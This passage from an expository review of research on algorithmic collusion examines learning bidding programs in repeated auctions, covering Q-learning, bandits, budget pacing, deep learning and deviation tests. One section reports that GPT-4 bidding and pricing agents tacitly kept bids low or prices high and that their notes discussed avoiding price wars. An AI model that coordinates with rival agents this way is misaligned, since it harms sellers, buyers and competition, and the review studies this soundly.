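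Exploration explains less of the loss for ROI maximisers. With a negligible reserve, bidding randomly in 5% of first-price auctions would lower their ROI by about 6%, roughly half of the 11.6% loss under epsilon-greedy. Thompson sampling does not make random bids at a fixed rate, yet its loss was 6.7% when bidders maximised ROI and only 0.3% when they maximised profit.

The ROI objective may be harder to learn from wins and losses. Suppose the rivals bid half their values, which is the ROI equilibrium with a negligible reserve. A bidder with value 0.5 who bids 0.25 wins one auction in four at a return of 1, for an average of 0.25. A bid of 0.10 wins one auction in 25 at a return of 4, for an average of 0.16. The lower bid has a 44% chance of losing all of its first 20 auctions. Programs tend to abandon a bid that starts badly and to correct one that starts too well, so this noise should push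 them towards higher bids that win more often. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that revenue was above equilibrium in every first-price experiment with ROI maximisers.

They also had the three algorithms compete against one another. With profit maximisers, first-price revenue was 0.500, and each algorithm lost about as much as it had against copies of itself. With ROI maximisers, revenue was 0.363, which is 5.5% above equilibrium. Epsilon-greedy lost 10.3%, Exp3 2.8% and Thompson sampling 18.4%. Thompson sampling's loss varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.9 percentage points.

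Revenue helps show whether an 18% loss came from bidding too high or too low. An ROI maximiser whose two rivals play the equilibrium, again with a negligible reserve, would lose about 18% by bidding either 27% too much or 43% too little. The overbid would raise revenue by 11%, and the underbid would reduce it by 9%. Since revenue was above equilibrium, the Thompson bidder was probably overbidding, at least at some values.

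The clearest case of overbidding is the Q-learning result from the December 2024 preprint, where ROI maximisers had a loss of 14% and first-price revenue was 0.406, 18% above equilibrium. If every bidder had bid 18% too much at every value, the loss would have been only about 3%, so the programs must have made much larger errors at some values than at others.

The starting scores may have contributed. A starting score of 100 is high enough to make profit maximisers try every bid, but ROI rewards are larger. If the preprint's ROI bidders also started at 100, a bid with an average return above 1 would have ended up with a score above 100, so a bidder that found such a bid early could have kept making it without trying lower bids.

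One result in the preprint does show low revenue and a large loss together. The bidders used epsilon-greedy to maximise return on spend, with a budget for each auction. First-price revenue was 0.523, compared with 0.544 in equilibrium, and the loss was 24%. Exploration is especially harmful to these bidders because they are penalised for prices near the budget. Winning at a price of 1, for example, incurs a penalty of 4.6, while the item adds at most 1. The revenue shortfall is only 4%, about half the standard deviation between runs, so it is weak evidence of suppression.

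### Why the low bids disappeared

Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner suggest that low bids are hard to sustain because bidders with certain values could gain by bidding more. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Q-learning programs with a known value could also have gained by bidding more and still settled on low bids. The chance of a gain raises a program's bids only if it discovers the better bid and keeps making it.

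The private-value programs had many more chances to do so. Each copy of epsilon-greedy made about 24,000 random bids in a run, which is more than 1,100 at each point on the grid. The original Q-learning programs made only about 125 random bids each.

Private values probably help too. When two programs with fixed values both bid 0.30, every auction is a tie, and each program's results depend on a single rival bid. When values vary, a program faces a range of rival bids even if its rivals' strategies stay the same, so a slightly higher bid wins slightly more often and its advantage no longer depends on breaking one particular tie. Two programs are also less likely to raise and lower their bids together, because they usually have different values and so use different copies.

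The preprint's Q-learning results for profit maximisers suggest that the low bids did not depend on the algorithm alone. When Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner gave the original algorithm private values and a third bidder, revenue was 0.506, slightly above the equilibrium revenue of 0.496. The loss was 2.1%.

This setting, however, adds both private values and a third bidder to the original experiment. Banchio and Skrzypacz had already found that a third Q-learning bidder made low bids harder to sustain, so the extra bidder could account for part of the change. The reason for using three bidders applies only to ROI maximisers, so an experiment with two profit maximisers would show how much difference private values make.

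### Other learners and other value distributions

Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner computed equilibria for bell-shaped distributions, but their learning bidders always drew evenly spread values. In *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions*, Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues (2026) looked at other distributions. They studied projected gradient ascent, a close relative of SODA, and asked why such methods end up near the equilibrium even though the standard convergence proofs do not cover first-price auctions.

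For some distributions, bidders with no regret can still end up far from the competitive equilibrium, however fine the grid. Bürgermeister and colleagues defined a smaller set of outcomes that accounts for how gradient learners adjust their bids, and measured its size on different grids. In many cases the set shrank towards the equilibrium as the grid became finer, including for some distributions where the no-regret condition alone was too weak. However, gradient learners need to know the expected profit of every bid, while the bandit algorithms in the main experiment learn only from the bids they make.

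*Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (Ipsen and Skoulakis, 2026) studies algorithms with a stricter guarantee than no regret. A no-swap-regret learner could not have gained, on average, by replacing one of its bids with another throughout, such as bidding 0.35 every time it bid 0.30. In the paper's experiments, bidders with independent random values ended up close to the Bayes-Nash equilibrium, and faster than the theory guarantees. These bidders also have more information than those in the main experiment, because their algorithms use rivals' past bids.

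Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of scores with a neural network, which can use much more information to choose an action. Most of the evidence comes from pricing, where the results are mixed. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning (2025)* reports prices closer to the competitive level with deep learning than with Q-learning. Frick found that deep learning reached collusive prices in some runs, and sooner than Q-learning, but still took 50,000 periods, or almost six years if sellers change their prices every hour. Advertising programs could get through 50,000 auctions much faster.

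### What the experiment leaves out

In the simulations, the same three bidders meet in every auction and the distribution of values stays fixed. In real markets, supply and demand shift and competitors come and go. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner argue that similar auctions follow one another so quickly that conditions may be roughly stable while the programs learn. They cite a figure of 24 billion impressions a day on Google's display network, or about 10 million every 36 seconds. But the same three advertisers would meet in only a tiny fraction of those auctions. Some algorithms that work well in a stable market would also be slow to adapt when it changes. Epsilon-greedy, for instance, gives old and new results equal weight, so after 400,000 auctions a change in the rivals' bids would barely move its averages at first.

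The bidders have no budget limits either. Real advertisers often use pacing, which scales their bids down to make a budget last. When a rival slows its spending or runs out of money, the competition changes for everyone else. This links the auctions, so the equilibrium of a single auction may be the wrong benchmark.

The experiment also assumes that bidders know what each item is worth before they bid. A real firm has to estimate what showing an advertisement is worth, partly from whether people click on it or buy something, and it gets this information only for auctions it wins. Recording a reward of zero for a loss is therefore a simplification. A firm that underestimates the value of some users will bid too little for them, rarely win, and collect little data that could correct the mistake. Its bids would stay low without any collusion. The simulated bidders cannot make this error because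 they know their values.

The most important omission for collusion is memory. Each program keeps a running estimate for every bid but no record of the previous auction, so it cannot punish a rival for bidding higher. If collusion requires that kind of deterrence, the design rules it out, whatever the programs learn. The absence of low bids shows that these programs did not arrive at them by accident, but it is little evidence about programs that can react to their rivals.

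Programs with memory have learned to punish in other settings. In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026), two deep-learning traders that can see past prices and actions each have to sell a holding within a fixed time, and their sales push the price down. In all ten trained pairs, both traders had lower costs than in the Nash equilibrium. The researchers then trained a trader against a frozen version of the learned schedule to find a profitable deviation. When they forced one trader to make that deviation at the first step, the other sold faster. The deviating trader lost more from this reaction than it would have gained without it, while the other trader's average payoff was almost unchanged. The game is not an auction and has only two players, but it shows that memory can change what programs learn.

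Experiments with deep learning can also give bidding programs information that independent bidders would not have. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026), the programs do not communicate when they submit bids, but during training the networks that evaluate their choices can use joint market information. Collusion among such programs would not show that separately trained bidders would also collude.

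Finally, the experiment fixes what each program maximises, but a firm can choose this. Bichler, Ewert and Ockenfels (2025), in *Equilibrium Analysis in Markets with Asymmetric Utility Functions*, computed what happens when two profit-seeking firms choose how much risk their bidding programs take. A risk-seeking program bids less because its objective favours a small chance of a large profit over a better chance of a modest one. With values between 0 and 100, two risk-neutral programs earned 16.7 each in the first-price auction. If one firm switched to the most risk-seeking setting, its profit rose to 17.1, and if both did, each earned 18.5. Choosing risk-seeking programs is therefore an equilibrium between the firms. Even if these programs learned their assigned objectives perfectly, they would bid below the equilibrium of a single auction between profit maximisers.

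### How the claim changed

Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner drew a stronger conclusion in their 2024 preprint than in the published 2026 article. In the preprint, they described algorithmic collusion as "an exception and not the rule". They reasoned that a stable, repeated market gives algorithms the best opportunity to collude, so if collusion did not appear there, it was "unlikely to emerge in a more dynamic environment". In the article, they still write that a stable market gives algorithms a clear opportunity to find and sustain low bids, but they state that their results do not show that collusion is unlikely in real advertising markets.

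The published claim fits the evidence better. The earlier argument holds if real markets are just noisier versions of the simulated one, since noise probably makes coordination harder. But real bidding programs may remember past auctions, which could make coordination easier, and neither version of the experiment tests that.

The published article also leaves out the known-value auctions, and with them Q-learning and UCB1, the two algorithms that had bid low against copies of themselves. There is a case for dropping Q-learning, because Bichler and colleagues found little evidence, in their review of algorithmic pricing, that sellers use it widely. But the three algorithms that remain had all reached equilibrium against themselves when values were known. The preprint's private-value experiments left out UCB1 as well, so neither version tests whether it still bids low when values vary.

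## When is a low bid collusion, and when is it failed learning?

Bidders that remember past auctions, unlike the programs in the private-value experiments, can retaliate against a rival that outbids them. If each expects the other to retaliate, bidding low can be the most profitable choice for both.

### Low bids as an equilibrium

Suppose two profit-maximising bidders meet in repeated first-price auctions with a negligible reserve price. In each auction, each bidder draws a new value uniformly between 0 and 1. In the equilibrium of a single auction, both bid half their value, and on average each earns 1/6 and the seller earns 1/3.

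Now suppose both bidders instead bid the reserve whatever their value, and a coin toss picks the winner. If either ever bids more, both bid half their value in every later auction. As long as neither does, each wins half the time, pays almost nothing, and earns 1/4 on average, while the seller earns almost nothing.

Whether the rule holds depends on the bidders' patience, measured by their discount factor δ. A bidder with value *v* expects *v*/2 from following the rule and *v* from bidding slightly above the reserve. The gain from breaking the rule is therefore largest at a value of 1, where it is 0.5. In each later auction, the bidder expects to earn 1/6 instead of 1/4, a loss of 1/12. Discounted, these losses add up to (1/12)·δ/(1 − δ), which exceeds 0.5 when δ is above 6/7, or about 0.86. At δ = 0.9, a bidder with value 1 expects a total of 2.75 from following the rule and 2.50 from breaking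 it. At δ = 0.8, the totals are 1.50 and 1.67, so the rule no longer holds.

At δ = 0.9, each bidder's strategy is a best response to the other's in the repeated auction, so neither loses any utility by playing it. But the relative utility loss in the single auction is 50%, because a best response to a rival who always bids the reserve would earn 1/2 on average. Two programs that had got stuck bidding the reserve would produce the same bids, revenue and 50% loss.

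Real bidders probably have enough patience, since the next auction is often seconds away. Detecting a deviation is harder. A bidder who sees only wins and losses can't tell whether the rival outbid it or won a coin toss after a tie. Private values can also hide deviations. Suppose the two bidders tried to sustain bids of a quarter of their values, which would also earn each of them 1/4 on average. A bidder with value 2/3 should bid 0.167 and expects to earn 0.333, but could bid 0.25, win every time and earn 0.417. A rival who saw the 0.25 bid couldn't tell it from an honest bid by a bidder with value 1. Only a long record with too many high bids could expose the cheating.

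The single-auction loss is 14% for this second scheme and 50% for bidding the reserve, yet the second scheme is harder to police. The size of the loss is therefore a poor guide to whether punishment could sustain the bids.

### Forcing a deviation

Researchers can test for punishment by making one program deviate and watching how the other responds. The usual version of the test comes from the 2020 pricing experiment by Calvano and colleagues, in which two Q-learning sellers could see the previous period's prices. It has three steps:

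1. Let the programs learn until their strategies stop changing. In the pricing experiment, the best price in every situation had to stay the same for 100,000 consecutive periods.
2. Force one program to make its most profitable short-term deviation for a single period, while the other follows its learned strategy.
3. Return control to both programs, record what they do, and compare the deviator's discounted profit with what it would have earned otherwise.

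In the pricing experiment, the price war that followed a forced price cut usually ended within five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable for the seller forced to make it in more than 95% of cases. When the cut was small, both sellers then charged even less than the forced price. This further drop is hard to explain as a gradual return to stable prices, but it makes sense as punishment.

Overshooting would matter even more in an auction. Suppose two bidders with a known value of 1 both bid 0.30, and the researcher forces one of them up to 0.35. If the other bidder only wanted to win the next auction, it would respond with 0.40. If it jumped to 0.90, it would give up most of its own profit, which is easier to explain as punishment. A later return to low bids is weaker evidence of collusion, because the bids of Q-learning programs with no memory also came back down.

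With private values, a rival's bid also changes when its value does, and this random variation would hide much of its response to a deviation. A researcher could run two copies of the simulation with the same values and other random draws, and force the deviation in only one. Any difference between the copies would then come from the deviation.

The test can still mislead. *Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) shows that strategies without any collusion can produce the same price pattern after a forced cut. The one-period deviation may also be the wrong one to try, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found better deviations that were profitable. They also found that forced price increases led to the same price drop as forced cuts.

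Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, respond to similar evidence that programs punish price increases. They still count the behaviour as collusion because the grim trigger, a textbook strategy that never forgives a deviation, also punishes higher prices. They admit that the behaviour is puzzling for programs that learn purely by trial and error. Their defence works for punishing increases, but a deviation that remains profitable despite punishment is a more serious problem, because the punishment doesn't deter it.

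### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano and colleagues call collusion genuine when programs keep prices high because they anticipate retaliation, and spurious when the programs are "simply missing opportunities to earn more". In their 2023 simulations, two sellers offer an identical product that costs 1 to make and that buyers will purchase at any price up to 2. The sellers choose from 15 prices, and competition should push them to the lowest one above cost, about 1.07.

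When the sellers had no memory, their final prices depended on how they explored. Sellers that began with neutral scores and tried random prices at a rate that faded over time almost always ended at 1.07, and never more than one step above it. Sellers that relied on optimistic starting scores, with no random exploration, settled at much higher prices. When the two methods were combined, more random exploration brought prices closer to cost. The effect of starting scores on Q-learning bidders, described earlier, fits this pattern.

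The researchers then let the sellers see the previous period's prices and varied the discount factor. With random exploration, prices were competitive at low discount factors and rose as the discount factor increased, until the sellers earned more than 80% of monopoly profits. These sellers punished forced deviations. With optimistic scores, prices were high even when the discount factor was close to zero. Fear of retaliation can't explain those prices, because it doesn't deter sellers that care only about the present. These sellers also didn't punish forced deviations.

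Lowering the discount factor is an unreliable way to separate the two kinds of collusion when bidders use Q-learning. In the replication by Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner, a lower discount factor raised the bids of programs that had no memory and so could not have been punishing anyone.

Random exploration can also prevent genuine collusion. Bichler and colleagues report, in their review of algorithmic pricing, that Abada and colleagues found no collusion between Q-learning sellers that explored enough. Exploration makes each rival less predictable, so responding to its last price is less useful. In the experiments that find genuine collusion, exploration fades slowly, so sellers explore enough to find a better price but little enough by the end for threats to work. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2025) gives conditions on the learned scores under which sellers with a one-period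 memory stay at high prices permanently once experimentation ends.

### How often does Q-learning find a punishing strategy?

Den Boer and colleagues reduced the 2020 pricing experiment to two prices so they could examine every possible strategy. Each seller chooses either the competitive price, 1.47, or the monopoly price, 1.93.

| | Rival charges 1.93 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from charging 1.93 | 0.338 | 0.118 |
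| Profit from charging 1.47 | 0.368 | 0.223 |

A strategy chooses a price for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous period, which makes 16 strategies and 256 pairs. Only three pairs can be equilibria, and in each, both sellers use the same strategy. That strategy can be always charging the low price, the grim trigger (charging the high price only if both sellers did so last time), or "win-stay, lose-shift" (charging the high price if the two prices matched last time and the low price if they differed).

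Win-stay, lose-shift would pass the deviation test. A seller that undercuts earns 0.368 instead of 0.338, a gain of 0.030. Because the prices differed, both sellers charge the low price in the next period, and the deviator earns 0.223, a loss of 0.115. The prices then match again, so both return to the high price. Without random exploration, undercutting is unprofitable at discount factors above about 0.27, and the experiment used 0.95.

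In 1,000 simulations, 41% of the pairs learned win-stay, lose-shift, 2.4% learned the grim trigger and 3.6% learned the competitive strategy. The other 53% settled on strategies that were not in equilibrium, although their prices may still have been high. Genuine collusion was therefore common, but an average price would combine it with a larger group in which at least one seller could have done better by changing strategy. Collusion became rarer as exploration faded faster, with 46% of pairs reaching one of the two punishing equilibria in another run with the same settings, 16% when exploration faded ten times faster, and 1% when it faded a hundred times faster.

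Den Boer and colleagues also explain why the process is slow. While the rival still often charges random prices, threatening to punish it is ineffective, so the punishing equilibria do not exist yet. In their simulation, win-stay, lose-shift became an equilibrium only after 12,308 periods, when the chance of a random price had fallen below 29%. After that, both sellers had to happen to try the high price simultaneously, often several times, before it looked profitable to each.

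A central objection in *Artificial Collusion*, in the version *Management Science* published in 2026, is that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales that do not matter for the firm's own objective. With a discount factor of 0.95, a profit 100 periods away counts for 0.6% of the same profit now, so a firm with that objective would not value collusion that begins after 12,000 periods. The article also finds that a simple alternative pricing rule outperforms Q-learning. For collusion to emerge, the sellers must start at the same moment with the same algorithm, settings and available prices, and the article suggests that firms would need an explicit cartel agreement to arrange this.

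The timescale objection is weaker in auctions. A program that enters 12,000 auctions an hour would hardly discount profits an hour away, so a discount factor of 0.95 per auction would be unrealistic for it. The need for identical, synchronised programs matters more, because low bids in the auction experiments also depended on the programs being alike. The published article leaves open whether autonomous collusion is a threat. It concludes that competition agencies have no reason yet to be overly suspicious of pricing algorithms, except those that carry out a cartel agreement or are coded to collude.

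### Can bidders without memory collude?

In the deviation test, Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learning bidders cannot punish a rival that deviates. Suppose both bid 0.30 for an item worth 1, and the score for that bid is 35. If one is forced to bid 0.35 once, it earns 0.65 instead of an average of 0.35, and its rival loses. The rival's score for 0.30 falls from 35 to 34.98, exactly as it would after losing a tie-breaking coin toss, so the rival normally bids 0.30 again and the profitable deviation goes unpunished.

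A longer deviation does provoke a response. If the rival's next-best bid has a score of 33, about 118 losses in a row bring its score for 0.30 below that, and the rival tries another bid. This could look like retaliation, but the deviator has earned 0.65 in each of those 118 auctions. At the programs' discount factor of 0.99, these profits are worth 45 in total, compared with 35 for staying at 0.30 forever, so deviating would be more profitable even if the program earned nothing afterwards. When the rival's next-best score is closer to 35, the rival responds sooner, and whether deviating is profitable depends on what the deviator earns afterwards.

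Under the stricter definition, which Calvano and colleagues say economists generally accept, these low bids are not collusion. The definition also helps predict whether low bids will last. A firm would gain by replacing its stuck program with a better one, so competition between software suppliers should gradually eliminate spurious collusion. It would not eliminate genuine collusion, because a better program would learn that outbidding the rival is unprofitable.

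Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, use the broader definition of collusion, which does not require threats. They take it from Abada, Harrington and colleagues, who thought it premature to be more precise. The seller loses the same amount whatever the bidders' reasons, and a definition that required threats would exclude the clearest case of low bids in the auction literature. Outside a simulation, it may also be impossible to force a bidder to deviate to see whether the others retaliate.

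The disagreement matters mostly for remedies, because calling both cases collusion hides that they may respond differently to the same remedy. Telling bidders the lowest winning bid can undo spurious collusion but, as noted earlier, could make genuine collusion easier to enforce.

### Deep-learning agents

Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game*, trained several kinds of learning agents on a model of public procurement. Firms bid to sell and the lowest bid wins, so collusion means high bids. Each firm can submit either a fair price or a collusive price that is higher by a fixed factor, and the collusive price earns something only if every firm chooses it.

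With two identical firms and a contract worth 1, the fair price is 0.5. If the collusive price is 0.75, the firms earn 0.375 each on average when both choose it and 0.25 each when both choose the fair price. If only one chooses the fair price, it earns 0.5 and the other earns nothing, so each firm does better by choosing the fair price whatever the other does. The agents generally did not learn to coordinate, and when they did, they relied heavily on self-reinforcing trends.

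This is moderately good news for sellers and public buyers, but the game has only two bids and treats all revenue as profit. A firm that undercuts the others can take the whole contract, so undercutting is attractive and easy to find. The model also assumes all firms value the contract equally, as the original Q-learning experiment did.

Results from pricing and trading are less reassuring. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2025) analyses the collusive strategies of learning agents that sell limited stock over a fixed period, as airlines do. A fixed end should make collusion harder, because nobody can punish a deviation made in the last period. The deep-learning traders described earlier also had a fixed deadline, yet one retaliated when the researchers forced the other to deviate.

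### Bidders that read and reason

Language models need no training in the auction and can interpret a written record of past bids. Fish and colleagues tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 in a repeated first-price auction modelled on Banchio and Skrzypacz's. Two bidders valued the item at the same amount, *v*, which was 1, 3.2 or 10 depending on the run. After each auction, the bidders learned whether they had won and the lowest bid that would have won. Competing bidders should bid *v* or a cent less.

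Before each auction, the model received its value, the results of up to 100 previous auctions, and its own notes in two files, one for plans and one for insights. It wrote down its observations, updated the files and chose a bid. The model could communicate with its rival only through its bids, and the instructions did not mention collusion.

Both versions of the instructions made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the model to explore many strategies. The only difference was that one included a reminder that lower bids lead to lower payments and higher profits from winning, while the other included a reminder that higher bids make winning more likely. Fish and colleagues ran 12 runs of 300 auctions with each version, four for each value of *v*. The last column below is calculated from the profits, assuming that the item always sold.

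| Reminder in the instructions | Bids | Average profit per bidder | Implied revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bids mean lower payments | Often well below value | 0.115*v* | 0.77*v* |
| Higher bids win more often | About equal to value | 0.006*v* | 0.99*v* |

The reminder about payments reduced the seller's revenue by more than a fifth. Q-learning bidders lowered their bids much more, which brought average revenue down to 0.24, but this happened over a million auctions. The language models also bid low even though they saw the lowest winning bid, information that had brought Q-learning programs close to equilibrium.

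These results show bid suppression but do not establish its cause. If both bidders always bid 0.77*v*, either could almost double its profit by adding a cent. They may not have done so because they expected a reaction, failed to notice the opportunity, or were influenced by the reminder, which emphasises the benefit of bidding less. Fish and colleagues give an example from one run in which the model had an ordinary reason to bid low. It bid 0.90 for an item worth 1, won, and learned that 0.30 would have been enough. In its notes, it described the competition as low and planned a much lower bid. It then bid 0.40 and lost to a bid of 0.50.

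Fish and colleagues' evidence on retaliation comes from a companion experiment in which the same model set prices for two competing firms. They did not force any bidder to deviate. Of the 88,419 sentences they examined from the model's plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, they reset the simulations to an earlier period, replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and cleared its other notes. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by an average of 0.039, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered prices by 0.038.

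The models also reacted to each other's prices. Under the instructions that produced the highest prices, a rival's cut of 0.10 was followed by a cut of about 0.01 in the next period, and the effect then faded. Fish and colleagues interpret this as consistent with reward and punishment. But in this kind of market, a seller that cared only about current profit would also lower its price somewhat after a rival's cut. The 0.01 reaction is also small enough that undercutting might still have been profitable. When two models with different instructions competed, the one that priced closer to its short-term best response earned more.

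The researchers also tested whether impatience lowered prices by telling the model, in 12 runs, to prefer earlier profits to later ones. The average price was 1.685, almost the same as the 1.689 without this instruction, and the model's plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. Fully rational sellers should be less deterred by future punishment when they care less about the future. Either the instruction did not make the model less patient, or the threat of punishment was not what kept prices up.

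In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment, but not the auctions, with GPT-5.2, a newer reasoning model. Its average price was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. The reset method would make it straightforward to run a deviation test on language-model bidders. A researcher could return to an auction where both bid low, raise one bid by a cent, and let the models continue many times from that point, since their answers vary from run to run. If the rival then bid much higher and the deviator ended up with less than in reruns without the raised bid, that would be evidence of collusion rather than failed learning.

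## Does the payment rule change the answer?

Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learning bidders paid far less under the first-price rule than under the second-price rule. Other bidding programs pay more under the first-price rule, or almost the same under both. Which rule earns the seller more depends on how the programs learn, whether their values change between auctions, and whether a budget limits their spending.

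### Six experiments with one design

The March 2026 version of *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* compares the two payment rules across three families of bidding program. Rawat varies many settings at once, ten in the largest experiment. Each of the ten takes one of two values, such as two or four bidders, and the simulations cover 512 of the 1,024 possible combinations, twice each. The combinations are balanced, so comparing all the runs with two bidders to all the runs with four isolates the effect of the number of bidders.

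In the first experiment, Q-learning programs bid for an item they all value at 1. In the next three, each bidder draws a new random signal between 0 and 1 in every auction. The bidder's value is set in different ways, from the signal alone, which is the private-value case, to an equal mix of the signal and the average of the rivals' signals. The signals are independent, so in equilibrium both payment rules raise the same revenue throughout.

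Two of these three experiments replace Q-learning with contextual bandits, which predict the profit of each bid from the current signal. LinUCB and contextual Thompson sampling work like UCB1 and Thompson sampling, but for each bid they fit a straight line relating profit to the signal instead of estimating a single average profit. A straight line suits the private-value case because, against stable rivals, the expected profit from a fixed bid rises linearly with the bidder's value. The last two experiments use programs that manage a budget.

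The table gives average revenue late in each run. The last column shows how much revenue rose with four bidders instead of two, as a share of the experiment's average.

| Bidding program | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue | First-price gap | Four bidders instead of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, known value | 0.819 | 0.813 | +0.8% | +21% |
| Q-learning, signals | 0.432 | 0.486 | −11.0% | +24% |
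| LinUCB | 0.411 | 0.507 | −19.0% | +57% |
| Contextual Thompson sampling | 0.486 | 0.532 | −8.7% | +21% |
| Pacing, multiplicative | 4,441 | 4,073 | +9.0% | +54% |
| Pacing, proportional-integral | 4,109 | 3,193 | +28.7% | +37% |

The paper's introduction gives figures half as large for the effect of the number of bidders, because it measures each effect from the midpoint between the two settings.

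Rawat concludes that competition matters far more than the design of the algorithm. Adding bidders would have a large effect even if they all bid competitively, because equilibrium revenue with private values and no reserve rises from 0.33 with two bidders to 0.60 with four. The 21% rise with a known value of 1 is better evidence that more bidders reduce bid suppression, because equilibrium bids there are close to 1 whatever the number of bidders.

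Raising the Q-learning discount factor from 0 to 0.95 cut revenue by 11%, half the effect of changing the number of bidders, although the paper's discussion lists the discount factor among the negligible settings. The learning rate and the starting scores had no significant effect on revenue. Neither did a tenfold change in how strongly the proportional-integral pacing program reacts to its spending.

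Memory had opposite effects in the two Q-learning experiments. Letting programs see the previous winning bid raised revenue by about 4% when values were known. With signals, adding information about the previous winner cut revenue by about 22%. The drop could be the start of collusion, but it could also be slow learning, because a program that keeps separate scores for each past outcome updates each score less often. Rawat does not try to separate these causes and does not report utility loss, which would at least show whether the bidders could have done better.

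In the three experiments with signals, the first-price shortfall was larger with four bidders than with two. For Q-learning and Thompson sampling, the coefficients imply almost no gap between the payment rules with two bidders and a gap of about 0.10 with four. For LinUCB, they imply a gap of 0.05 with two bidders and 0.15 with four. The paper describes the Q-learning shortfall as smaller with four bidders, but its coefficients imply the opposite.

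### Why the Q-learning result differs from the 2022 finding

First-price revenue rose from 0.24 in the 2022 experiment to 0.82 in this one, while second-price revenue fell from 0.95 to 0.81.

The settings that Rawat varied explain little of this. The runs most like the 2022 experiment have two bidders, a discount factor of 0.95, and programs that update only the bid they made. The significant effects for that combination add up to a first-price shortfall of only about 0.02, so the cause is more likely to be features that all the runs share.

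Exploration is the most obvious explanation for the first-price results. Rawat's programs start by bidding entirely at random and reduce the randomness over the first 90,000 of 100,000 auctions. If the decline is steady, that makes about 45,000 random bids, compared with about 125 in the 2022 experiment. This much exploration also overwrites the starting scores, which would explain why they stopped mattering. This fits the effect of random exploration on Calvano and colleagues' sellers without memory.

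The bid grid may explain the fall in the second-price auction. The highest bid in the 2022 experiment was 0.95, just below the value, so a losing program could always gain by matching it. On the new grid, bids go up to 1. If one program bids 1, the other earns nothing whatever it bids, so every pair of bids that includes a 1 is an equilibrium of the second-price auction. Some of these equilibria have low prices. For example, if the other program bids 0.3, the price is 0.3. Rawat did not test either explanation.

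The paper also compares revenue with equilibrium, but that comparison is hard to trust for known values. It reports that Q-learning revenue averaged 1.08 times the benchmark, when the average ratio should be at most about 1.02. Average revenue was about 0.82, while the lowest first-price equilibrium on this grid gives 0.80 and truthful second-price bidding gives 1.

### Bidders that pace a budget

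An advertiser may enter millions of auctions a day, too many to work out a separate bid for each. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (Filos-Ratsikas, Kokkalis and Latifian, 2026) describes the standard shortcut, in which the advertiser multiplies every value by the same number, the pacing multiplier, and bids the result. Software adjusts the multiplier so that the budget lasts.

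Rawat's first pacing program sets each bid by dividing the value by a number μ, which rises when spending runs ahead of schedule. Suppose the budget is 500 for 1,000 auctions, so the target is 0.5 per auction. After each auction, the program multiplies μ by e^(0.032 × (payment − 0.5)). If the bidder pays 1.5, μ rises by about 3% and the next bids fall by about 3%. If it loses and pays nothing, μ falls by about 1.6% and bids rise. The second program, a proportional-integral controller, compares total spending with the schedule and adjusts the multiplier according to the current gap and the sum of past gaps.

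The size of the budget had the largest effect on revenue. A budget four times larger raised revenue by 94% of the average in the first pacing experiment and 72% in the second. The first-price rule's advantage also came mostly from the larger budgets. The first-price auction earned about 4% more in the first experiment and 6% more in the second with small budgets, and 11% and 41% more with large ones. The smaller gap with small budgets makes sense because bidders who spend their whole budget under both rules pay the seller the same total.

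A weakness of this comparison is that its result depends on the bidders' objective. The first pacing experiment includes value maximisers, which try to get as much value as the budget can buy, and profit maximisers. The two rules raised almost identical revenue from value maximisers, so the whole first-price advantage came from profit maximisers, which paid about 30% more under that rule.

The program bids v/(1 + μ), treating each unit of money as costing 1 + μ. This is the right bid in a second-price auction, but a profit maximiser should not use it in a first-price auction, where the program pays its own bid. With a large budget and μ near zero, it pays almost the full value and makes almost no profit. The first-price rule therefore earned more partly because these bidders never learned to shade their bids. The experiment shows what happens when firms use the same pacing formula under both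 rules, but it is weaker evidence about firms that adapt their bidding to the rule.

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues study bidders in many simultaneous first-price auctions who choose their multipliers to maximise profit. They prove that such bidders may have no equilibrium in which each settles on one multiplier, even with two bidders and two items. For example, suppose Ana values two items at 1 each, and Ben values only the second, at 0.6. Ana's single multiplier makes her bid the same on both items. When Ben bids below 0.5, Ana profits most by bidding just above him and winning both items, but Ben then gains by raising his bid. When he bids above 0.5, Ana does better by bidding close to zero and winning only the first item. Ben then gains by lowering his bid, and the cycle repeats.

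1. If Ben bids almost nothing, Ana outbids him and wins both items for almost nothing.
2. Ben then bids slightly more than Ana, and they keep raising their bids.
3. Once Ben's bid passes 0.5, Ana would earn less than 1 from winning both items, because her multiplier also raises what she pays for the first. She drops her bid to zero and takes the first item for free.
4. Ben now lowers his bid to almost nothing, and the cycle starts again.

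The seller receives low prices during part of every cycle although nobody colludes, and there is no single equilibrium price to compare them with.

Budget pacing can also be mistaken for collusion in revenue data because it lowers bids, but Rawat points out that the remedies conflict. Switching to the second-price rule raised revenue with LinUCB bidders and lowered it with pacing bidders.

### When losing bidders stop learning

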